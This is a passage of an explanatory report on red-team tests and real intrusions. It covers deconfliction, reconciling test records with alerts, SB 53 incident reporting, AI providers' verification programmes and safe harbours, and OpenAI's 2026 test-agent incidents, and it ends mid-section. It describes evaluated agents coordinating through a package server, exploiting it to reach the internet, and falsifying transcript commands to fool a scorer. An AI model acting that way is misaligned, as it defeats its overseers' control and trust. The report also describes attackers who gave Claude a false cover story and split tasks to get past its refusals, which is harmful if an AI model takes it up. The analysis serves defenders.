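Expel compared the two groups in its own incident data. *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?* (Shank and Nahorney, 2026) reports that red teams caused 32.2 per cent of the incidents Expel saw in cloud infrastructure. Cloud incidents made up 2.5 per cent of the total, so red teams working in the cloud caused about 0.8 per cent of all incidents. Expel then sorted the incidents by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate purpose, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection.

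In the cloud, red teams focused more on getting in and gaining extra privileges, while real attackers spent more effort exploring what they had reached. Red teams also tried to move from one machine to another, which real attackers did not do. Command and control, which means directing malicious software from outside, appeared only in real attacks.

On endpoints, such as laptops and servers, attempts to obtain passwords and other credentials made up a share of red-team activity 17 percentage points higher than their share of real attackers' activity. Attempts to evade defences were more common among real attackers, with a share 13 points higher. Expel saw no red team steal data or set up a way to keep its access after a restart.

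An analyst shouldn't treat these differences as rules. The figures come from one vendor, Expel, and its own customers, and Expel gives percentages without the number of incidents in each group. They also cover only activity that Expel's monitoring team was alerted to. CISA's red team used command and control, moved between machines and set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, and the defenders didn't detect it during the first phase. A monitoring company's incident data would probably leave out a test like that.

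The comparison is more useful for deciding which alerts to check first. If the rules of a test forbid copying data out of the network, an alert about such copying should go to the top of the queue. But Shank and Nahorney want red teams to imitate real attackers more closely. If red teams do, their tests will probably become more useful but harder to distinguish from real attacks by their tactics.

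### When the red team must stop

MalcomVetter calls the presence of a real attacker alongside a known tester "cohabitation". His red team's rules required the team to stand down until deconfliction was complete. Standing down stops the testers from adding new alerts while responders sort the old ones.

An intruder may have used the same entry point as the red team. CISA's testers got into the federal organisation through a web server with a known, unpatched flaw. They promptly told the organisation's trusted agents, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install the available patch. About two weeks after the testers got in, someone published code for exploiting the flaw. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw, but CISA doesn't say on whose systems.

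CISA criticises the organisation for failing to investigate the affected servers thoroughly. Finding the red team's traces there would not have ruled out another intruder, because anyone else could have used the same flaw. An organisation that learns about a serious flaw from its red team should therefore both install the patch and search for other intruders.

GitLab's red team sometimes delays reporting a flaw to see whether the defenders notice. But it contacts the incident response team immediately if the flaw is publicly exposed and realistically exploitable, and exploiting it would harm the business or expose sensitive data.

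If a red team had to stop for every unexplained alert anywhere in a large company, it would rarely get any work done. A reasonable rule, proposed here, would require it to stop in any of these situations:

- The control team can't explain an alert on a machine, account or part of the network that the test has used.
- The red team finds a tool, account or connection that belongs to neither it nor the organisation.
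- An outsider may have gained access to the red team's machines, its keys or the test record.
- The responders need people or systems that the test is tying up.

When the testers stop, they shouldn't start cleaning up, because deleting their tools could destroy the traces of an intruder who had used them. But any remote-access programs they leave running could give an intruder a way in, and would keep setting off alerts. The testers should give the responders a list of these programs, so that the responders can copy each one and then disable it.

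Whoever halts a test agent should save a copy of its sandbox before shutting it down, because the automatic clean-up at the end of a run might otherwise delete the evidence.

### Keeping the two sets of evidence apart

The monitoring team now has to investigate the intruder without treating the red team's work as part of the same attack. In the second phase of the 2023 assessment, when CISA's testers were working openly with the defenders, the testers helped by identifying which events came from their own activity. The remaining events pointed to unexpected behaviour by the network or its software, or possibly to a real adversary.

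This method depends on a complete test record. If a tester forgets to record a step, it will look like an intruder's, and the responders may waste time on it. An overly broad entry, such as "tested the file servers all afternoon", is worse because analysts could attribute everything an intruder did there to the test.

The responders should keep one untouched copy of all the evidence and sort it in a separate index. They can label each item "test", "intruder" or "undetermined", and record the reason and who decided. If someone later finds a mistake, they can change the label without losing any evidence. The intruder's case file then refers only to items labeled "intruder" or "undetermined".

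Some machines will have traces of both the red team and the intruder. The responders should treat these machines as the intruder's when they repair the damage, even if the red team got there first. They should also change every password the red team stole, because the intruder may have found it in the same place or taken it from the red team's files.

The test's records are evidence too. The ECB wants messages between the testers, control team and test manager stored securely, to show who approved what. It also expects testers to delete the firm's sensitive data from their machines after delivering their final documents. If a real intrusion has occurred, they should delay this deletion until the investigators agree to it, since those machines may hold the only record of what the testers saw.

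### When the test may resume

An organisation should decide in advance what must happen before it resumes a test paused because of a real intrusion. At a minimum, the responders should know how the intruder got in, have removed the intruder's access, and have determined the cause of every alert from machines that both the intruder and the testers used. The control team lead and the person in charge of the incident should both agree to the restart. In a TIBER-EU test, consulting the test manager would also make sense.

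The monitoring team also needs time to recover, because a team that has just spent three nights chasing an intruder won't perform normally. If the test was unannounced and the responders have learned about it, the organisation can continue openly or wait several weeks until they no longer expect it.

The red team should restart with new addresses, accounts and tools, and the control team should mark the old ones as expired. Nobody then has permission to use the old ones, so any use of them is suspicious. If an old test account logs in the following week, either the red team has left a program running or the intruder still has access.

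## How is a test reconciled with the alerts afterwards?

After the test, the organisation compares the red team's record of what it did with the alerts and tickets that show what the monitoring team saw. The comparison shows which attack steps the defenders missed. It also turns up alerts that don't match anything the red team did, some of which may come from a real intruder.

### Telling the monitoring team

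After an unannounced test, the control team first has to tell the monitoring team that the attack was a test. In TIBER-EU tests, the control team does this early in the closure phase at the latest, because the monitoring team then has to write its own report. The ECB wants the monitoring team to write this report after receiving at least a draft of the red team's report and before the replay, in which both teams go through the attack together. A purple-team exercise follows, no later than ten weeks after the attack phase ends.

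The control team should export the alerts, tickets and analysts' notes before anyone on the monitoring team reads the red team's draft. Otherwise, an analyst who has read that the red team stole a password at 01:45 may sincerely but mistakenly remember suspecting the server involved. The ECB asks monitoring teams to support their account with evidence such as ticket numbers and creation times, which makes such mistakes easier to catch.

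Ten weeks would be far too slow for test agents that run every night. An organisation that tests continuously should compare each run with the alerts on the next working day, while the engineer who launched it still remembers why.

### Joining the two timelines

Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Blue Team Test Report Guidance*, which Norway's central bank issued in May 2024, notes that the TIBER framework had no formal requirements for the contents of the monitoring team's report. The ECB's 2025 guidance does have them. For each attack step in the red team's report, the monitoring team must provide:

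- the actions it detected
- the matching log entries, if there are any
- any searches for intruders and any changes to the defences, such as new firewall or detection rules
- a timeline that combines both teams' actions.

Changes made during a test affect its results. If an analyst adds a detection rule at 02:00, an alert at 02:30 doesn't show that the original rules would have caught the attack.

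The ECB suggests starting with the red team's timeline and adding the defenders' actions to it. The monitoring team records which tool detected or blocked each step, how people responded and whom they told, or explains why the defences failed if the step was missed. Norges Bank divides the misses into visibility gaps, where the logs have no record of the step, and detection gaps, where the step was logged but no alert followed. The bank expects the red team to explain its steps and to update its own report if the defenders need more detail.

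In the invented example below, a test agent has permission to attack two servers, web-01 and files-03, and the monitoring team doesn't know about the test. The agent takes six steps, and the monitoring tools raise eight alerts, A to H.

| Time (UTC) | Test record | In the logs? | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Step 1: scanned web-01 for open services | Yes | A at 01:04, B at 01:06 |
| 01:20 | Step 2: logged in to web-01 with a guessed password | Yes | None |
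| 01:45 | Step 3: read stored passwords on web-01 | Yes | C at 01:52 |
| 02:05 | No entry | Yes | D at 02:05: login to a finance employee's mailbox from an unfamiliar address |
| 02:10 | Step 4: logged in to files-03 with a stolen account | Yes | E at 02:16 |
| 02:30 | Step 5: created an administrator account on files-03 | Yes | F at 02:41, G at 02:43 |
| 03:05 | Step 6: copied a dummy payroll file to the red team's server | No | None |
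| 03:20 | No entry | Yes | H at 03:20: new rule forwarding that mailbox's messages to an outside address |

The analysts dismissed A and B as routine scanning, and nobody opened C until the morning. At 02:35 an analyst investigating E declared an incident. Colleagues later added D, F, G and H to it because they came from the same night.

Four of the six steps raised at least one alert:

**Share of steps detected = 4 / 6 ≈ 67 per cent**

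Step 2 is a detection gap and step 6 is a visibility gap. If a step counted as detected only when an analyst recognised that night that it was part of an attack, only steps 4 and 5 would qualify, and the share detected would be 33 per cent. The organisation should choose its definition before the test, when nobody knows which one will give the better result.

Reconciliation also requires deciding what counts as a step. An agent might make 400 tool calls in such a night, 350 of them for the scan. Since the monitoring tools detected the scan, counting each call as a step would give a detection rate of at least 87.5 per cent, even though nobody noticed the payroll file leaving.

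For the four detected steps, the first alert came after 4, 7, 6 and 11 minutes:

**Mean time to detection = (4 + 7 + 6 + 11) / 4 = 7 minutes**

This average leaves out the steps that nobody detected, so it can improve when a team detects fewer steps. If the tools had missed step 5, the mean would have fallen to about 5.7 minutes and the share of steps detected to 50 per cent. Anyone who reports one figure should therefore report the other. Both are rough after a single test, since one more detected step would have raised the share from 67 to 83 per cent.

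Norges Bank also suggests analysing response times and how well the defenders contained the attack. Here the analysts declared an incident 95 minutes after the first step. They then failed to stop the agent before it copied the payroll file 30 minutes later.

### The alerts that match nothing

Alerts D and H have no entry in the test record. They show a login from an unfamiliar address and, 75 minutes later, a rule that forwards mail outside the company. The agent may have gone out of bounds, someone may have left a step out of the record, or the employee may be travelling. But an intruder stealing email would also produce these alerts.

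To settle this, the investigators need both the gateway log and the source addresses in the mail system's logs, because the agent may have reached the mail system from files-03.

They should find the cause before the organisation closes the test, because afterwards the testers delete their files and move on to other clients, and old logs expire. D and H may also be overlooked, since they now belong to the same incident as the test's alerts. According to Microsoft, classifying an incident in its Defender security software gives every alert in it the same classification. An analyst who marked the night's incident as a test would therefore mark the mailbox intruder as a test too. D and H need an incident of their own before anyone classifies the current one.

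Sometimes a tester remembers a step they forgot to log that explains an alert. The control team should mark the new entry as late and accept it only if a log outside the tester's control supports it. Otherwise, people who want to finish the report will be tempted to attribute every unexplained alert to a forgotten step.

The joined timeline can't show an intruder who set off no alerts. But the monitoring team has to search the logs for missed steps anyway, and it can look for other people's activity in the same search. In the example, it should check whether anyone besides the agent logged in to web-01 with the guessed password.

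### Cleaning up

Once the investigators have copied the evidence they need, the red team can remove what it left behind. The ECB warns that leftover files and other traces may put systems at risk or confuse later investigations. A later test agent may also find and use these traces, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

The list of leftover items starts with the "left behind" entries in the test record. The monitoring team adds anything else it has found, noting when and where it was found and whether the red team had told them about it. The ECB wants the monitoring team to thoroughly check the items that are hard for the testers to remove themselves, and to delete them in consultation with the testers.

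In the example, the organisation has to delete the administrator account from step 5, change the guessed password and all the stored passwords the agent read, and cancel the keys it issued for the test. Someone other than the testers should then try the old accounts and search for the hashes of the test files.

Suppression rules are easy to miss during cleanup because the same rule may exist in two places. Microsoft advises customers who suppress an alert in Defender to create a matching rule in any separate system that collects their alerts. Whoever cleans up after the test has to delete both rules.

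The changes defenders made during the test also need review. A detection rule that an analyst wrote may be worth keeping, but a block on the red team's rented address probably isn't, since the next customer to rent it may be harmless.

### Labelling the alerts

An alert about a test is awkward to classify because the monitoring tool correctly raised it, but there was no attacker. It could be mistaken for a tool error if labelled a false positive, or for a real attack if labelled a true positive.

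Defender therefore has a third category, "informational, expected activity". Microsoft explains that such alerts can also help catch real threats, whereas customers generally don't want to see false positives again. Microsoft Sentinel, which collects alerts from many tools, uses the term "benign positive" for activity that is suspicious but expected. Expel's *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections* has a closing category, "Testing", reserved for "verified internal testing activity".

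Verification matters because an alert's resemblance to a test is weak evidence that a test caused it. Thinkst Canary sells decoy devices that raise an alarm when someone touches them, and it adds a note to alerts that look like a scan by one of Microsoft's security products. The company's *Why am I seeing this note?* warns customers not to ignore these alerts automatically, because an attacker could easily imitate the scan. It tells them to confirm first that the source address should be running such scans.

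Wrong labels distort later decisions about the detection rules. Suppose a rule that flags new administrator accounts raises 20 alerts in a year. Six come from real attacks, ten come from tests and four are false alarms, so the rule's error rate is 20 per cent. If analysts label the test alerts as false positives, the rate appears to be 70 per cent, and somebody may switch off a good rule. If analysts label the test alerts as attacks, the company appears to have suffered 16 such attacks instead of six.

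The labels can also affect automatic detection. Microsoft says that classifying alerts helps train Defender for Endpoint, its product for protecting computers, to raise more true alerts and fewer false ones, but it doesn't explain how much weight a single label has. A model trained on test alerts labelled as false positives would learn to treat an attacker's methods as harmless. Labelling all the test alerts as attacks is less harmful, but the model may become too closely tuned to this particular red team. Test agents make both problems worse because they can produce more alerts in a week than real attackers do in a year.

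Mislabeling an intruder's activity as a test can also mislead other analysts. Defender shows them how colleagues classified similar alerts, so they may dismiss later alerts caused by the same intruder.

Two separate fields would avoid most of this. One would record whether the tool correctly detected an attack technique, and the other whether the activity came from a test, an intruder or ordinary work. Relabelling should also leave the analyst's original label in the history, because in an unannounced test the analyst's judgement at 02:35 is part of the result.

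### When a test has to be reported

Labelling activity as a test can also influence whether a company reports an incident to the authorities, but the label doesn't settle whether the company must report it. California's law on the most powerful AI models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is an example. SB 53 requires frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

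The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage
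- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

None of these has an exception for tests. If an agent escapes from an evaluation and someone dies as a result, the developer has to report the incident, even if it planned the evaluation carefully.

The fourth kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

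The exception is for evaluations that test for deception, because "this behavior" refers to the deception. If a laboratory builds an evaluation to find out whether a model will lie to its monitor, and the model lies, the laboratory doesn't have to report it under the fourth definition. If the evaluation measures hacking skill and the model falsifies its logs to hide what it did, the exception probably doesn't apply. The laboratory then has to ask whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

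Published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in disagree on whether SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, and arguably not deception. Their reading fits the law's wording better. They still doubt that OpenAI had to report the break-in, mainly because it caused limited financial harm and no injuries, which makes it hard to establish that catastrophic risk increased.

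They also wrote in July 2026 that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, METR found that some agents had falsified the commands in their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. But it seems the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer counts as the developer's "controls or monitoring".

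The state took the view that the law didn't apply. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the same doubts would arise there.

The exception depends on what an evaluation was designed to elicit, so a laboratory should write down the purpose before each run. A purpose written after an incident would be poor evidence, as would one broad enough to cover anything the model did, such as "to elicit any undesirable behaviour".

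Because of the 15-day limit, a laboratory also can't wait until it has reconciled the whole test to settle the legal question. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", and a developer that filed an alert under "test" in March and changed the label in May might have to argue about when the 15 days began. Someone should screen any sign of deception, escape or injury as soon as it appears. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

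An event that falls outside SB 53 can still lead to a lawsuit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its testing, including the Hugging Face break-in. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and alleges a public nuisance. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

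The reporting rules may soon cover more tests. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. In September the governor asked how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations of 18 November would expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but they are not yet law.

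### Correcting a report about a test

A company may also report an attack and then find that it was a test. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", but the law doesn't require this and has no procedure for withdrawing a report. An honest mistake seems unlikely to lead to a penalty, because the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that knowingly leaves a wrong report uncorrected would have a weaker defence.

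Correcting the report also keeps the public incident figures accurate, because from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The office may also pass individual reports to other state agencies or the federal government, so the developer should ask who received the original and make sure they get the correction.

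In its correction, the company should state which activity the test explains, who authorised the test and how the company established this. It should withdraw only the part of its report that covers that activity. If the company in the example had told the police about the whole night, it could now explain the events on web-01 and files-03, but it would have to leave the report about the mailbox in place until someone found out who had logged in.

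## How do AI companies tell testers from attackers among their own users?

A model provider usually can't check alerts against a test record, as a bank can when it has tested its own defences. If the testers use another company's AI model, that company sees hacking requests from a customer's account, but it has no copy of the contract that permits the test and no control team to call. An attacker can send the same requests and claim they are part of a test.

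### What the provider sees

The provider receives every prompt and generates every answer. When the model works as an agent, the provider also sees its tool calls, such as a command to scan a server, and the results that the customer's software returns. The provider may see that an agent has logged in to a payroll server but not know who owns the server or whether the owner agreed to the login.

Companies often can't tell testers from attackers by the wording of a request either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The user may want to fix the code or to break into a system that runs it.

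Providers defend against abuse mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of abuse in the traffic. A classifier can block a request or flag it for a person to review. Both defences also stop some legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many cyber defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

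A classifier that examines one request at a time can miss an attack spread over hundreds of them. To catch it, the provider has to compare requests across days and accounts, which it can do only if it keeps them. Some customers have "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit such customers' access to its more permissive models. The company is especially cautious about customers who reach a model through another company's platform, because it may know less about the user and the purpose of the request.

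### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group of hackers who had told Claude they were testers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

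The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced it that it was doing defensive security testing. Claude had no way to check their claim.

Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for flaws or checking whether a password worked, and gave the tasks to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own and didn't reveal the attack's malicious purpose to the instance doing it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. A security firm might well run an authorised test with AI agents in much the same way.

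Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It doesn't explain which evidence disproved the claim that this was testing. The table lists what its investigators found, with an assessment of whether an authorised test could look the same.

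| What Anthropic found | Could an authorised test look the same? |
|---|---|
| Mostly open-source penetration-testing tools | Yes, testers use the same tools |
| Thousands of requests, at several operations per second | Yes, if AI agents carry out the test |
| Simultaneous attacks on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries | Possibly, but the testers would need permission from every one of them |
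| Stolen data sorted by its value as intelligence | Rarely, because a tester usually needs only enough data to prove access |
| Signs that the operators passed their access to other teams for continued use | No, unless the owner had agreed to it |

Monitoring software can easily measure the tools and the request rate, but neither distinguishes this campaign from a test. The choice of targets is more revealing, but it is visible only when someone looks at many sessions together. The last two signs appear after the attackers are inside.

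A provider could tell a test from an attack sooner by asking a senior contact at the apparent target whether the organisation had ordered a test. Anthropic notified affected organisations, but it doesn't say that it asked any of them this.

The account comes from Anthropic alone, and the company published no addresses or file hashes that outsiders could use to check it. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it would have missed anything the group did with another company's model. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for hacking and started prototyping systems that detect autonomous attacks earlier.

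### Access programmes for hacking work

Claude had to judge the operators' story from the conversation alone. OpenAI and Anthropic now also check some customers outside the conversation and relax safeguards for those who pass.

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and split it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Anthropic first gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations in April, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It already had a broader scheme with a single level of access, and in October it replaced that level with the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

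| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as incident response and malware analysis |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including checking whether a reported flaw is real |
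| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |

Approval can greatly affect which requests a model will complete for a customer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models comply with advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters, it completed 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only to Daybreak Red customers, completed 95.0 per cent.

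The small gain from removing the filters suggests that the model's own training accounts for nearly all the refusals in this evaluation. GTG-1002's operators used a cover story to get past the same kind of training in Claude. A customer with Daybreak Red hardly needs one, because the specialised model rarely refuses. The checks before approval therefore have to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevented before.

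### What each check establishes

**A registered account** lets the provider link requests made on different days and block further requests from that account, but it is weak evidence of who the user is. People can register under a false name, take over someone else's account or open several of their own, and GTG-1002 used more than one account.

**An identity check** connects the account to a real person or business. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to have a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

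These checks would have required GTG-1002's operators to show that they belonged to the firms they named. But a state could still pass them by setting up a real company, and so could a genuine employee who decided to misuse the access. Anthropic makes it harder to set up a company for this purpose by asking for more evidence from small testing firms that lack a recognised accreditation or similar proof. These firms need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with professional certificates and some evidence of recent work for a client.

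Someone who passes every identity check can still use the model to attack a former employer or another target without permission.

**Proof of authority over the target** would deal with this directly, but it is the least developed check. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm must prove its professional standing and get separate approval before using the programme for clients. OpenAI permits work only on systems that customers own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and relies partly on legal attestations.

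Neither company's published rules require customers to submit the authorisation for each test. If a customer falsely confirmed that they had permission, the provider would have a clear reason to withdraw access, and the confirmation might help in court, but it wouldn't stop the attack. OpenAI's policy also prohibits activity "in excess of granted authorization", which covers testers who start with permission and then go beyond it. But OpenAI would have to know what the permission covered to notice a breach.

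One proposal is for the provider to ask for the list of permitted targets before a test and compare the agent's tool calls with it. Another is for the provider to give the tester a code to publish on the target website. The code would show that somebody who controls the site had cooperated, but not that this person had authority to approve an attack. An intruder who already controlled the site could also publish the code.

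**A separate test environment** can mean a separate workspace at the provider. Anthropic requires customers who use its developer console to assign the relaxed safeguards to a workspace other than the default. OpenAI lets organisations switch Daybreak on for chosen projects and users. This separates the red team's requests from those of the customer's other staff, much as a test marker does inside a company, but the provider still doesn't know whether the red team is attacking the right server.

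The environment can also be a sandbox that holds a copy of the target. OpenAI advises customers to keep security work away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. If the agent can reach only the customer's own copy, permission from anyone else hardly matters. But the provider doesn't run the sandbox, so it has to rely on the customer's assurance that the boundaries hold.

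### Why approved customers still need watching

Verification can make monitoring more accurate even though it doesn't prove authority. In an invented example, 1,000 accounts ask a model for help with break-ins. Testers hold 990 of them and attackers hold ten. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of the testers, so on average it flags nine attackers and 49.5 testers:

**Testers' share of flagged accounts = 49.5 / (49.5 + 9) ≈ 85 per cent**

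If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would cut off more than five testers for each attacker. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the testers pass a verification check, and one attacker does too. The unverified group then contains 99 testers and nine attackers. The same classifier flags about five of the testers and eight of the attackers:

**Attackers' share of flagged unverified accounts = 8.1 / (8.1 + 4.95) ≈ 62 per cent**

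Suspending an account first and asking afterwards is easier to justify when the account is unverified. Among the verified accounts, the classifier would still flag about 45 testers and probably the one attacker, so the provider has good reason to ask the customer about the activity before suspending the account. But it can't ignore the flag, because the verified attacker has the most capable model and the fewest safeguards.

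Anthropic requires data retention by default for everyone in its programme so that it can monitor for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for certain models can use the programme for internal work without retention, which leaves Anthropic with fewer records to review if something goes wrong. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

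### Researchers who test the model itself

Outside researchers also attack AI models to find out whether the models will produce dangerous or illegal material. The provider owns the model, so it can authorise these tests itself, sometimes by choosing the testers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic has run an invitation-only programme that rewards people for finding ways around its protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

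Researchers who test a model uninvited may look just like abusers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or justification while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images.

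The paper withholds details of most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that their informal discussions with other researchers missed people who had been deterred from doing this work. In their review of company policies, which is easier to check, they found evidence of an appeals process for suspended users at only three of seven developers.

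A ban can also disrupt a researcher's other projects, which may need the same account. Some researchers avoid studying the most serious risks because they fear a ban, while malicious users don't have the same worry about their careers. Longpre and colleagues argue that strict enforcement can therefore discourage honest people from studying the flaws that attackers exploit.

They propose that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers' accounts. The researchers must stay within scope, avoid harming users, protect private data and promptly report what they find.

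The technical safe harbour could work in two ways. Universities or other trusted bodies could review researchers in advance and give them access through keys that the company can trace. Each body would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. Or the company could keep its present controls but offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with an independent reviewer. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to the legal promise that the company doesn't decide alone who acted in good faith.

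### What companies have adopted

After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope unclear.

A standard version followed two years later, when HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, published its "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor" in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that they also promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check for it before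 starting.

A company that promises not to sue a researcher can still close their account. The access programmes offer more protection against that, but only for some kinds of work. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, while the red-team tiers are open only to organisations. Anthropic's programme changes only its safeguards against hacking, so it doesn't help someone testing whether Claude will give dangerous biological advice. Anthropic also keeps "sole discretion" to withdraw access, the same power that Longpre and colleagues objected to in its earlier safe harbour.

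### Would an exemption protect attackers too?

Providers argue for restricting access because intent is hard to judge. OpenAI accepts that its restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith, but says that defensive and harmful actions can be hard to tell apart. It therefore grants extra access based on identity and trust. The same reasoning counts against a broad exemption for research, because attackers would claim it too. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be doing defensive testing even without a safe harbour to invoke.

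Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects conduct, which can be judged afterwards. People who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose the protection, so attackers would gain nothing from it. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, since a lawsuit comes after the event anyway. A state-sponsored group also has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

The answer is weaker for the technical safe harbour, because the provider has to decide whether to suspend an account while the activity is still going on. If Anthropic had needed to complete a review before each ban, GTG-1002 would have had more time inside its targets' networks. Longpre and colleagues recognise that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty, and suggest either advance review or a fair appeal. Both seem compatible with stopping an attack quickly, because advance review would not protect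 someone who merely claims to be a researcher, and an appeal can follow an immediate suspension.

The risk of waiting also depends on what the user is attacking. If a researcher is trying to make a chatbot produce insults, the provider can leave the account open for a day while it asks questions, with little risk of harm. Waiting is riskier when the user is seeking instructions for a weapon, because the answer itself may be dangerous. If an agent is breaking into another company's server, the provider should suspend the account at once unless it already has evidence of permission, and restore it quickly if the test proves genuine. A tester with a signed contract then loses a few hours, which the control team can allow for when it plans the test.

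## How did OpenAI's responders read the alerts from its own test agents in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised three alerts about agents in its own evaluations. OpenAI knew who had launched each run and could read the agents' transcripts, which should have made the agents easier to recognise than those of a customer who claims to be a tester. It could also switch them off. Yet it let the run continue after the first alert, restarted within two days of the second, and took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs after the third.

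Most of what is publicly known about these decisions comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, in which the company describes its own conduct.

### A message board on the package server

The sandboxed agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server running JFrog's Artifactory. They were allowed to install packages from the server, but not to exchange messages through it, use it to reach the internet or take control of it.

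The test agents began misusing the server well before the first alert. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file it needed for its task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The team therefore had evidence of out-of-bounds activity a month before the first of the three alerts. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom the team told.

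### 27 June: the right source but the wrong verdict

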